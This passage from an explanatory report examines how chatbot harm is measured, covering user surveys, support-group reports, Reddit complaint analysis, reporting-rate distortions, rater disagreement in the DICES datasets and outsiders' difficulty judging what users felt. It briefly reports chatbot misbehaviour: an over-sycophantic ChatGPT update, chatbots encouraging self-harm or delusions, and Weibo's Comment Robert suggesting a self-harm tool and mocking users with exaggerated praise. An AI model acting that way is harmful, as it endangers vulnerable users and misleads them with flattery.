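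Surveys of teenagers use milder words. The American non-profit Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology, reports in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* that about one in three teenage users of AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) puts the figure at 34% and describes the survey as nationally representative, with 1,060 respondents aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. Since 72% of respondents had used a companion at least once, that is roughly 260 teenagers.

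The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Robb's *AI Companions Presentation* shows that the teenagers also read that it was not about homework helpers or voice assistants that just answer questions. Some may still have had ChatGPT in mind, since Axios notes that general chatbots counted if teenagers used them as companions. Feeling uncomfortable is also a low bar. A teenager could feel uncomfortable because of a sexual advance, but also because a character in a horror story was frightening, as intended.

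Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed more than a thousand people aged 9 to 17. One in six of those who had used AI chatbots had seen inappropriate material, and only a third of these had told a trusted adult. Telling an adult is different from filing a report with a company, and a teenager may have good reasons to avoid doing either. But if two-thirds of these children don't tell an adult they trust, a company is unlikely to hear from many of them.

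### The small group who said ChatPal made them feel worse

In *A Multilingual Digital Mental Health and Well-Being Chatbot (ChatPal)*, Potts, Lindström and colleagues (2023) asked users whether ChatPal had changed how they felt. The chatbot offers activities such as breathing exercises and mood diaries, and mostly lets users choose from ready-made replies. The researchers recruited 348 people in rural parts of Northern Ireland, Scotland, the Republic of Ireland, Sweden and Finland to use it for 12 weeks.

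Of these, 98 answered a feedback survey inside the chatbot. Just over half (51) thought ChatPal had improved their well-being, and 41 noticed no change. Six felt worse, three slightly and three significantly.

About 6% of those who answered felt worse, but 250 people didn't answer. If none of them felt worse, the share among everyone who enrolled would be under 2%. If people who disliked ChatPal were more likely to stop using it before the question appeared, the true share could be well above 6%. Many people dropped out, with 283 completing the first questionnaire, 41 the one at six weeks and 23 the last.

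The questionnaires also measured well-being, without asking what had caused any change. Of the 37 people who completed the main scale at the start and at six weeks, 19 scored lower the second time and 16 scored higher. Well-being goes up and down anyway and the study had no comparison group, so these scores don't show that ChatPal caused the declines. The scores may also differ from users' own reports of harm, because a person may get worse without blaming the chatbot, or blame it for a bad month that had other causes.

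The table sets out who was asked in each survey and what they were asked about.

| Survey | People in the denominator | Experience | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rousmaniere and colleagues | US adults with mental health conditions who used language models; exact group unclear | A harmful or inappropriate response | 9% |
| Mental Health UK | People who used chatbots for mental health support | Harmful information about suicide | 11% |
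| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teenagers aged 13 to 17 who had used AI companions | Discomfort with something a companion said or did | 34% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | Chatbot users aged 9 to 17 | Seeing inappropriate material | About 17% |
| Potts and colleagues | 98 ChatPal users who answered a feedback survey | Feeling worse because of ChatPal | 6% |

These percentages all count people, most of whom had probably received many replies. If each person in the first row had received 1,000 replies, and the affected 9% had received one harmful reply each, then 9 in every 100,000 replies would have been harmful. Harmful replies can therefore be extremely rare even when nearly one user in ten has received one.

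### People who come forward on their own

Surveys of a few hundred people can easily miss the worst cases, which are rare and may leave people too ill to answer. Support groups hear about some of these cases. One such group, The Human Line Project, received 237 responses to a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin and colleagues removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, then analysed the remaining 185.

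A third of the reports mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and about one in six mentioned the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide. Someone other than the person affected wrote each of those four, so a feedback button would never have collected them.

Reports also differed depending on who filled in the form. Loss of insight, meaning that people don't recognise their beliefs as symptoms of illness, was 38 percentage points more common in reports by relatives, partners and friends than in self-reports, and isolation was 54 points more common. Part of the gap in isolation may be because the form for relatives asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others. Morrin and colleagues add that families may be more likely to report the most severe or noticeable cases.

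Relatives missed things too. Of the 95 people who reported on themselves, 12 were under 18 and 13 had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of the 90 people whom others reported on, only one was under 18 and only two had used Character.AI. Parents may know little about such conversations, which would fit with how rarely children tell adults about inappropriate material.

Morrin and colleagues call the study "preliminary signal detection" and say it can't show how common these harms are or whether chatbots caused them. About two-thirds of the reports involved ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users by early 2026. Dividing the number of ChatGPT reports by the number of users would give a tiny but meaningless rate of harm, because most people have never heard of the group that collected the reports.

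The timing is equally hard to interpret. In most of the 86 reports that dated the onset of harm, it began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and it also let the chatbot remember earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes, but note that more people were using chatbots by then. The timing of the form may also matter, because people filled it in from August onwards and may have been most likely to report recent harm.

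### Half a million complaints on Reddit

Reddit has far more complaints. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, started with 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in 1,000 forums. They used a Google language model to select about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI and sort them into 12 categories. A post could belong to more than one category.

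The largest category was frustration and dissatisfaction (45% of the posts), followed by invented or inaccurate content (16%), psychological distress (14%) and technical faults and outages (14%). Much of what the researchers call harm is therefore closer to unhelpfulness. Nearly 100,000 posts were about minor annoyances, such as formatting errors and long-winded answers.

Half of the 82,024 posts about psychological distress expressed anxiety about AI itself, such as fear of losing a career to it, which has little to do with any chatbot reply. Another 19,100 concerned addiction or over-reliance, and 8,477 concerned grief over a companion that had changed or disappeared. Posts about severe mental health crises, including those in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or delusions, numbered 5,393, or just under 1% of the overall total.

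Two researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had selected and found that 30% did not describe AI harm. If that rate holds for the whole collection, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong in it. The researchers also checked 50 rejected posts, and their figures imply that the model had wrongly rejected one. At that rate, the model would have missed about 100,000 complaints among some five million rejected posts. Both estimates are rough because the samples were so small.

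The sorting was more accurate, with 89% of the checked labels correct. But the researchers checked only 129 labels across 59 possible categories and subcategories, too few to show how reliable the count of severe crises is.

Reddit's users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues chose the forums with the highest proportion of posts about AI harm, so they don't treat the posts as a sample of public opinion. They see the method as a way to spot new problems quickly, and it seems to work for this. Posts about the loss of a companion rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced a popular model called GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. People reported the loss within days. Someone who slowly became dependent on a chatbot would have no such event to prompt a post.

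### How reporting rates distort the count

The number of reports a company receives depends heavily on people's willingness to report, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies, and users find 1,000 of them harmful and another 100,000 merely unhelpful. If users report 2% of the unhelpful ones, the company receives 2,000 reports from those replies.

If users report 5% of the harmful replies, the company gets 50 reports of harm, and harm makes up 2.4% of all reports. If users report only 1%, the company gets 10 and the share falls to 0.5%, even though the chatbot did the same amount of harm.

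The general relationship is:

harm reports ÷ unhelpfulness reports = (harmful replies ÷ unhelpful replies) × (reporting rate for harm ÷ reporting rate for unhelpfulness)

In the example, there is one harmful reply for every 100 unhelpful ones. If users report harm 2.5 times as readily as unhelpfulness, the company sees 2.5 reports of harm for every 100 reports of unhelpfulness. If they report harm half as readily, it sees 0.5. The company knows the ratio of reports, but it can't work out the ratio of harmful to unhelpful replies without knowing how readily users report each kind.

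The trend can even point the wrong way:

| | Harmful replies | Share reported | Harm reports | Harm as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users report harm readily | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 2.4% |
| Users rarely report harm | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.5% |
| Harm doubles, and users rarely report it | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 1.0% |

If the chatbot went from the first row to the third, harm would double while its share of reports fell by more than half. A manager who looked only at the reports would think the chatbot had become safer.

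It is hard to say whether people report harm more or less readily than unhelpfulness. Anger and a wish to protect others could raise the reporting rate, while shame, illness, privacy concerns and not knowing where to complain could lower it. The rate probably also differs between kinds of harm. Someone who finds a reply offensive may report it immediately, while someone who has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may never want anyone to read the conversation.

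The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's replies. A news story about chatbot harm may prompt people to report old conversations, and a redesigned feedback menu may make the safety option harder to find. If the company in the second row made that option easier to find, and users began to report 5% of harmful replies instead of 1%, reports of harm would rise from 10 to 50. The chatbot would appear five times as dangerous, even though its replies had not changed.

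## Do people agree on which responses are harmful?

In the invented example, users found 1,000 of a chatbot's replies harmful, but other users might have objected to a different 1,000. Researchers test whether people agree by showing several people the same replies and comparing their judgements. Percentage agreement can mislead, because two people can agree about 96% of replies without ever finding the same one harmful.

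### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 replies. Each flags 20 as harmful, and 8 of the flags coincide.

| | Rater B flags it | Rater B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Rater A doesn't | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The raters gave the same answer for 976 of the 1,000 replies (8 that both flagged and 968 that neither did), so their raw agreement is 97.6%. But they agreed on only 8 of the 32 replies that at least one of them flagged.

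Nearly all of the agreement comes from replies that neither rater flagged, and the raters would have agreed on most of those even if they had flagged replies at random. If each rater flagged 2% of replies at random, both would flag a given reply 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02) and neither would flag it 96.04% of the time (0.98 × 0.98), so they would agree 96.08% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa divides the raters' improvement on chance by the largest improvement possible:

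kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.976 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.39

If the raters had never flagged the same reply, raw agreement would still have been 96%, but kappa would have been slightly below zero. If harm were common and each rater had flagged 500 replies, raw agreement of 97.6% would have given a kappa of about 0.95. Raw percentages, such as those for BlenderBot 3's users and crowdworkers, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each group objected.

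Kappa has a weakness when harm is rare, because it then depends on very few replies. With 12 shared flags instead of 8, it would have been 0.59.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

### The DICES conversations

Most safety datasets have only three to five raters per conversation, too few to show whether one group of people objects to things that another accepts. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more. They started with about 8,000 conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and drew two samples:

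- DICES-350 has 350 conversations. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, and every rater judged every conversation.
- DICES-990 has 990 conversations. The researchers recruited 173 raters in India and the United States, and each judged only some of the conversations, which gave about 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, made by combining three age bands with four ethnic groups. The raters were paid contractors who reported their own age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 57 women and 47 men. Nearly half of these 104 raters belonged to Generation Z, the youngest band.

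Raters read the whole conversation, which had at most five turns, and judged the chatbot's last reply. They answered 16 safety questions in DICES-350 and 24 in DICES-990, each with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The questions covered five subjects:

- content that could directly lead to serious and immediate harm
- unfair bias
- misinformation
- political affiliation
- breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand or raising a polarising topic.

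The researchers counted a rating as "unsafe" if it contained even one "yes", so the label covers much more than harm. A rater who noticed only a product endorsement counts the same as one who noticed dangerous instructions.

Some of the replies are also ambiguous. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, reproduces one of the 990 conversations. In it, a person has said they are fine, and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater might find this considerate, while another might think the chatbot was turning away someone who wasn't fine.

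In DICES-350, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) found alphas of around 0.2 for these ratings. With that mix of answers, an alpha of 0.2 means that two randomly chosen raters agreed a little under 60% of the time, compared with a little under 50% by chance.

Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that other measures show much higher agreement, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. They suspect that alpha may overcorrect for the larger number of "safe" ratings. But raters can disagree a lot even when a clear majority gives the same answer. If 70% of people call a reply safe and 30% call it unsafe, two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time.

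These figures don't show how well people would agree about a chatbot's everyday replies. Aroyo and colleagues chose the 350 conversations so that about half already had an "unsafe" label, and the people talking to the chatbot were trying to make it misbehave.

### Who flags more?

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) combined the two DICES samples, giving 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. It used a statistical model that separates the influence of demographic groups from that of individual raters and conversations.

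Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. One sentence in the paper's results reverses this, but its table and discussion both support this finding. Gender and ethnicity had little clear effect separately but mattered in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

The severity of a conversation also affected some groups' ratings more than others'. Indigenous women had an estimated 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe if experts considered it benign, and a 53% chance if experts considered it extreme. For White women, the estimates differed by only 11 percentage points. But the data included only ten Indigenous raters, so a few unusual individuals could have produced the difference.

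Raters' judgments also differed by country. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) found 107 conversations in DICES-990 that a majority of Indian raters, but not of American raters, would probably call unsafe, and 23 for which the reverse was true. A company that relied only on American raters would have recorded those 107 as safe.

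The 130 conversations are those where such a split was more likely than not. The count falls to 74 if the probability must exceed 70%, and to 13 if it must exceed 90%. The Indian raters in this analysis all belonged to one ethnic category, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of living in India from that of being South Asian.

### Do similar people agree?

Two groups can flag the same number of replies and still object to different ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore measured agreement in DICES-350 within each group and between that group and everyone else. Both scores in the table work like alpha.

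| Raters | Number | Agreement within the group | Agreement with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 |

Men agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with women, and Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant effect of age alone either. White men stood out more, largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed with each other less than they agreed with other people, so one Asian woman's ratings would be a poor guide to the group's.

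Some of these groups are tiny, and most of the differences are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Even the highest score in the table, 0.238, is low.

These results are compatible with the finding that younger raters flag more replies than older raters do. Younger raters could still disagree among themselves about which replies to flag.

### How much do demographics explain?

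Later studies have also found demographic differences, but show that they predict little. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 ratings of AI-generated images from people of different ages, genders and ethnicities. Agreement was low again, with a reliability score of 0.24. The researchers found significant differences between groups and describe demographics as a "crucial proxy" for people's different viewpoints.

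Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed eight datasets, including DICES-990 and that image dataset, as well as collections of offensive social media posts. On average, demographics and cultural background each accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters. The figures were 7.4% for demographics and 7.6% for culture in DICES-990, but only 2.7% and 1.4% in PRISM, where people rated their own conversations with chatbots.

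Most of the variation is therefore between individuals in the same group. In the combined DICES data, raters differed in how readily they said "unsafe" almost as much as the conversations differed in how unsafe they seemed. Saakyan and colleagues also cite 2025 research in which individual raters' behaviour predicted their judgements better than demographics did. They still recommend recruiting by culture and demographics, because finding out each rater's personal values is expensive.

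This is a reasonable compromise. A varied panel is more likely to include someone who notices a problem that others miss, but nobody can predict what a person finds harmful from their age, gender and ethnicity. Language models can't reliably predict it either. Saakyan and colleagues had several models predict the judgements of people from different cultures, and the models weren't consistently accurate.

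### What a majority vote erases

A majority vote reduces any number of ratings to one label. If 60 of the 104 raters in DICES-350 call a reply safe and 44 call it unsafe, the label is "safe", just as it would be if all 104 had called it safe.

With a small panel, the label also depends heavily on who happens to be on it. Suppose 40% of people would call a reply unsafe. A panel of three will label it unsafe by majority vote about 35% of the time, and a panel of five about 32%. A panel of 104 will nearly always label it safe, but someone who sees only that label can't tell that about 40% of the panel called the reply unsafe.

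The majority of raters can also disagree with experts. Aroyo and colleagues had safety specialists label the 350 conversations, and the specialists disagreed with the majority on 34% of them. The specialists said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%.

The raters may have missed dangers that the specialists recognised. But the specialists belonged to the team that writes the rating guidelines, so they may also have applied rules that mean little to ordinary people, such as the one on endorsements. The label alone doesn't show whether the raters missed a danger or the response only broke company policy.

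The people most directly concerned may be a minority of the annotators. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-generated image whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people. All the Black annotators rated the image safe, and all the others rated it unsafe. If there were more of the others, a majority vote would have recorded the image as unsafe and lost the Black annotators' opinion.

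In that example, the majority was more protective than the group concerned. The majority could be less protective when rating the diet plan that a chatbot gave to someone with an eating disorder, and a majority vote would then not show that the plan could hurt a few people.

### Do agreeable people give higher ratings?

Personality may explain some of the variation between individuals. Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, studied this with an experimental Amazon chatbot. They thought users would find an ordinary personality questionnaire dull, so they hid the questions in a story the chatbot told about a party. For example, the chatbot asked users whether they would have checked on a guest who looked sad.

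The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 2 for extraversion and for agreeableness, which is how sympathetic and cooperative a person is. They then compared these scores with each user's rating of the whole conversation, from 1 to 5.

Of the 760 people who were offered the story, 195 gave usable answers and a rating. Each extra point of agreeableness went with a rating about 0.3 points higher (p = 0.02). Extraverts also tended to give higher ratings, but that result was not statistically significant. The two traits together explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings.

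This evidence is modest because only two questions measured agreeableness, and the people who chose to hear the story may have differed from those who declined. Papangelis and colleagues also acknowledge that agreeable users may simply have had better conversations.

The study didn't include questions about harm. Agreeable people could plausibly also be slower to call a reply harmful, but they might instead be quicker to worry about its effects on other people.

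### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked about those two things separately, in a study of AI-generated images rather than chatbot replies. Each of the 637 participants looked at about 50 images from a set of 1,000, generated from prompts that people had designed to produce unsafe pictures. Participants rated how harmful or offensive they found each image, then how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find it.

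Most annotators (78.96%) gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. For about a quarter of all annotators, the difference was more than half a point on the five-point scale. Another 10.68% rated harm to themselves higher, and the remaining 10.36% gave equal average scores.

The size of the gap varied between groups. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

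| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

The ethnic groups differed more about harm to themselves (averages from 0.70 to 1.09) than about harm to others (1.04 to 1.24). The difference between men and women hardly changed when the researchers removed the 350 images concerning sex or gender, which suggests that it did not come mainly from women reacting to pictures that sexualised women.

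The wording of the question may have widened the gap between self and others. "Any other people" could mean the average person or the most sensitive person the annotator can imagine. Almost any picture would upset somebody, so an annotator who read it the second way would have had good reason to give a higher score. Wang, Díaz and colleagues note that they don't know whom annotators had in mind.

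The same uncertainty could affect ratings of chatbot replies. If a question asks only whether a reply is harmful, one rater may consider harm to themselves and another may consider harm to a vulnerable stranger. They could rate the diet plan differently even though both think it harmless for themselves and dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Asking separately about harm to the rater and harm to vulnerable people would show that they agree.

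### Error or real difference?

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between raters as error. On this view, some people misread the reply, misunderstand the question or click carelessly, and a larger panel averages out their mistakes. This works well when there is a right answer that everyone could in principle check, such as the correct dose of a drug.

Others see disagreement as information about who is harmed. If 95 people find the diet plan harmless and five with eating disorders find it dangerous, all 100 may be right about themselves. Averaging their ratings would then hide the danger to those five, which a safety team needs to know about.

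Both explanations probably apply to DICES. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Several kinds of evidence help, but none settles how much of the disagreement is error.

One way to test whether disagreement among raters is just error is to check whether it follows a pattern. Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic details among the raters, so that the "White men" in each shuffled version were a random set of people. If disagreement were pure error, the real groups should have looked like the random ones. Some didn't, which is evidence of real differences. But most of the variation doesn't follow demographic lines, so this test can't show whether that variation is error.

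Some people said "unsafe" far more often than others. Random slips are unlikely to explain this, since they should largely cancel out over 350 conversations. The people who said "unsafe" more often may have had a lower threshold for harm or read the instructions more strictly. Consistent answers don't show that a rater was careful, though, because someone who clicks "no" every time without reading is also consistent.

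Researchers try to remove careless raters, but this can also remove sincere dissenters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly or worked at an unusual speed, then inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand and excluded 31 people. The inspection was a sensible safeguard, but a study of disagreement should be especially careful about treating disagreement as a sign of bad work.

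Written comments can reveal causes of disagreement that don't show up in the ratings. In the image study, one prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Most annotators called the resulting picture violent, and some described a man covered in blood. Others noticed that the description mentioned paint. Because the image was ambiguous, these people could have disagreed even if they had identical views about violence. A clearer picture might remove that ambiguity, which adding more raters wouldn't do.

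The most direct way to tell whether raters disagree because of stable differences or noise would be to ask the same people to rate the same replies again. Suppose two raters agree on 60% of replies. If each repeats 95% of their own ratings a month later, most of their disagreement must come from stable differences between them. If each repeats only 62%, most of it is probably noise.

Thirteen people took part in both rounds of rating for DICES-990, so some may have judged the same conversation twice. Comparing their answers would be a small test of whether people rate the same conversation consistently, but *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* doesn't report such a comparison.

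Repeat ratings would need careful timing, because people may remember their earlier ratings after a day and may have changed their minds for good reasons after a year. Recalling a relevant personal experience could also change their answers.

Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a rater was right about the harm. The DICES raters were reading someone else's conversation, and they could all have missed what that person felt.

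## Do outside readers see the harm that the user felt?

Researchers can test this by asking a user and several outsiders to rate the same conversation. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers to chat with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 for about ten messages a side. In half of the 314 conversations, the worker described an emotional experience, and in the other half they asked about a topic such as the piano. The workers then rated their conversations from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how much they liked them. Three outsiders rated 96 of the conversations and were told to answer as if they were the user.

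Outside readers' ratings didn't match the users' very well. Their average liking had a correlation of 0.35 with the user's in the informational conversations and only 0.14 in the emotional ones, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 50 conversations.

One user wrote that they were about to make a big move. The chatbot replied "That's exciting!" and asked how they were feeling. The user rated how much they liked the conversation 1 out of 5, while outside readers gave it an average of 3.67. The user gave the chatbot 4 for empathy but 1 for how closely its style matched theirs.

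In the emotional conversations, users' liking correlated at 0.75 with how similar the chatbot's way of talking felt to their own, but outsiders' ratings of similarity didn't correlate with the users'. One user wrote rather formally about doing their taxes, and the chatbot kept answering with "Ah" and "huh". The user gave it 2 for similarity and the outsiders gave it 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user may have resented having to adapt to the chatbot, while the outsiders may have noticed only that the two ended up sounding alike.

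Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because the outsiders also disagreed with each other. Outsiders also may not judge each quality separately. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found that outside raters' scores for many qualities reflected one general impression. An outsider who finds Reply C pleasant might therefore also rate it as safe. Users can also blur qualities together. In the emotional conversations, their scores for empathy and liking had a correlation of 0.74.

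### AttuneBench: predicting what the user wanted

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected users' judgements of every reply instead of one rating per conversation. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as debt, siblings and breakups. They didn't know which of eight models they were talking to.

Participants rated their mood before and after each conversation, and could tag any turn where their feelings changed. Then they went back through the replies one at a time:

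- They answered at least ten yes/no questions about the reply, such as whether it made a moral judgement or gave advice before asking anything. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have preferred.
- The chatbot wrote a second reply based on those preferences, and the participant wrote a third, ideal reply.
- The participant compared the three replies in pairs and chose the better one each time.

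The researchers then asked 11 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to predict these answers from the conversation. Every model was better at predicting what participants said a reply had done (83% to 86% correct) than what they would have preferred (77% to 83%). Picking the participant's favourite reply was much harder. The best model, Opus 4.7, was right 65% of the time and the worst model 45%, when guessing would have given 50%.

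Three people also tried to predict participants' answers in seven of the conversations. One of them had been the participant in one of the seven, and so had to predict their own answers from weeks earlier.

| Who made the prediction | Yes/no preferences correct | Choices between replies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three human annotators, seven conversations | 74% to 81% | 50% to 72% |
| Average of 11 models, same seven conversations | 80% | 54% |
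| Best model for each conversation, chosen afterwards | 85% | 67% |
| One participant predicting their own answers | 80.5% | 60% |

People were no more reliable than models. The best annotator beat the best models at choosing between replies, but the worst did no better than chance. The annotators' agreement statistics imply that two annotators would give the same yes/no answer by chance a little over half the time, so 80% is fairly good but far from perfect.

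Most surprisingly, the participant matched only about 80% of their own earlier yes/no answers and 60% of their own choices between replies (last row). With other people's conversations, they had matched 73% of the yes/no answers and 64% of the choices. They also changed their answer about how well the chatbot had met their needs.

This result comes from one person and one conversation, so it is weak evidence of how consistent people usually are. But it suggests a problem with treating the user's rating as the correct answer. If users can't reproduce their own ratings, no outsider could match them perfectly, and some of the outsiders' apparent errors come from users changing their minds.

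The human annotators were especially bad at identifying what participants had wanted from the conversation, such as a chance to vent or help with a decision. Their answers overlapped with the participants' by only 7% to 19%. The best model's overlap was 71% across all 200 conversations, so the transcripts must have contained plenty of clues. Lubrano and colleagues think the annotators may have ticked too few options.

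All 11 models were worse at recognising the emotions of participants who had a mental health diagnosis. Their average score was 0.20 out of 1 for those participants and 0.31 for the others. If this holds more widely, automated readers would be least reliable for some of the people a bad reply could hurt most. But only five participants had a diagnosis, and the standard list of emotions may not have suited the way they describe their feelings.

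AttuneBench is also limited because three participants supplied 128 of its 200 conversations. None of the yes/no questions was directly about whether a reply had done harm, although some came close, such as whether it used alarmist language. The results therefore show how well outsiders can tell what a user wanted, which isn't quite the same as telling what hurt the user.

### Reading emotions in other people's posts

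Outsiders have trouble reading people's feelings even when no chatbot is involved. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 US social media users to submit posts they had written in the past year and label each with the emotions they thought it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled the same 729 posts.

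The researchers scored the readers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a reader's labels that were right with the share of the author's emotions that the reader found. They also tested whether people read emotions better in posts by someone like themselves. Three of the six human readers shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

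| Readers | Share of labels that were right | Share of the author's emotions found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

Readers who resembled the author were slightly better than other readers at recognizing the author's emotions. The difference was statistically significant, but they still missed most of those emotions. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

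AttuneBench found no consistent benefit from similarity, though with three annotators it could have detected only a large one. An early analysis with two annotators suggested that people were much better at predicting the answers of someone of their own gender. Most of that effect disappeared when a third annotator joined, which is a good reason to be wary of such findings from small groups.

The models did better than people mainly because they identified more of the authors' emotions. Even so, more than 60% of the models' labels were wrong according to the authors.

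Readers of all kinds did well when the author named the feeling, for example by writing "happy" or "thank you". They did badly when the wording gave few clues. One author wrote a sentence introducing a pet dove called Toki and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism, which few strangers would guess. Posts from Reddit discussions were also difficult because readers couldn't see the rest of the thread. Some authors also chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional.

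Li and colleagues treated writers' labels of their own feelings as correct. They suspected that some labels were careless, but kept them because nobody else can check what a writer felt. Similarly, an outsider may doubt a user who says a reply humiliated them, but has no better source for what the user felt.

These were social media posts, and people may express themselves more plainly to a chatbot they want help from. But someone who feels hurt by a reply may also stop typing, which leaves an outside reader with even less evidence of how they felt.

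### Kind words that felt like mockery

Companies often use automated classifiers to look for harmful text because they can't pay people to read everything. A study of a Chinese chatbot shows that such a classifier can miss what upset the user. The chatbot, Comment Robert, replies to people's posts on the social network Weibo, whether or not they want it to. Users share its oddest replies in a community called the "Robert Victims Alliance".

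Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, analysed 3,946 of these exchanges from 2024. They scored Robert's replies with Google's Perspective API, a program that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic or insulting, and the average scores were low for both. They then read a sample of the exchanges, concentrating on those where the user had expressed discomfort, anger or distress, and found hurtful replies that the program had scored as harmless.

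When one user complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades or tattoo needles, an early version of Robert cheerfully suggested another object they could hurt themselves with. In other cases, Robert repeatedly answered ordinary posts with exaggerated praise, and users felt mocked or harassed. The researchers call this "covert toxicity" because a joke or a friendly phrase hides the harm.

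Almost any human reader would see what was wrong with the reply about self-harm, so a better classifier could probably catch it too. Exaggerated praise is harder to recognize, because a reader who saw only one of the compliments might find it sweet. They would need to know how often Robert had done this and what the user had posted. In another example, a user hoped to win concert tickets and Robert wished that every city on their "music map" would be "sold out", which would be good for the band but bad for a fan who still needed a ticket.

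Most of Robert's replies may have been harmless, so a low average score doesn't prove that the classifier usually failed. Chen and colleagues give examples of harm it missed but don't report how often it missed harm. The people in the sample had also chosen to share their exchanges, probably because they were funny or shocking. Many of them liked Robert and gave it affectionate nicknames, so the word "victim" is partly a joke.

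The same words could also please one person and offend another. Many users who had posted something sad sounded happier after Robert's reply, while some who had posted something cheerful became angry, even when the reply was supportive. A program that scores the reply alone must give it the same score in both cases.

### The same advice for a different person

An outsider can also misjudge a reply because they don't know enough about the user's life. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for advice about health and money. They wrote questions that anyone might ask, such as whether to pay off debt or invest, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

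People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented users who might have asked these questions. Some of these users had good incomes, good health and people to help them. Others had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model rated each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first without any information about the user and then with the user's profile.

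| Invented user | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability, health advice | 5 | 4 (moderately safe) |
| Medium vulnerability, financial advice | 5 | About the same |
| High vulnerability | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

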